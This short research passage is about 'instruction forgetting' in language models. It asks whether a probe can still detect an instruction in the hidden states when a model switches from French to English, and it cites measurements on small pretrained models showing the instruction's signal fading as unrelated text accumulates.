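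The important question for instruction forgetting is whether a probe could detect the instruction as easily where a model has just switched from French to English as at turn 1. If it could, the model would be failing to act on the instruction. If the signal had faded, the instruction would have had less influence on the hidden states at that position. Xiang's measurements favour the second possibility for small pretrained models, because the difference between two prompts shrank in the hidden states as unrelated text accumulated. No one has made the same comparison in a chatbot that is breaking a rule it followed earlier.
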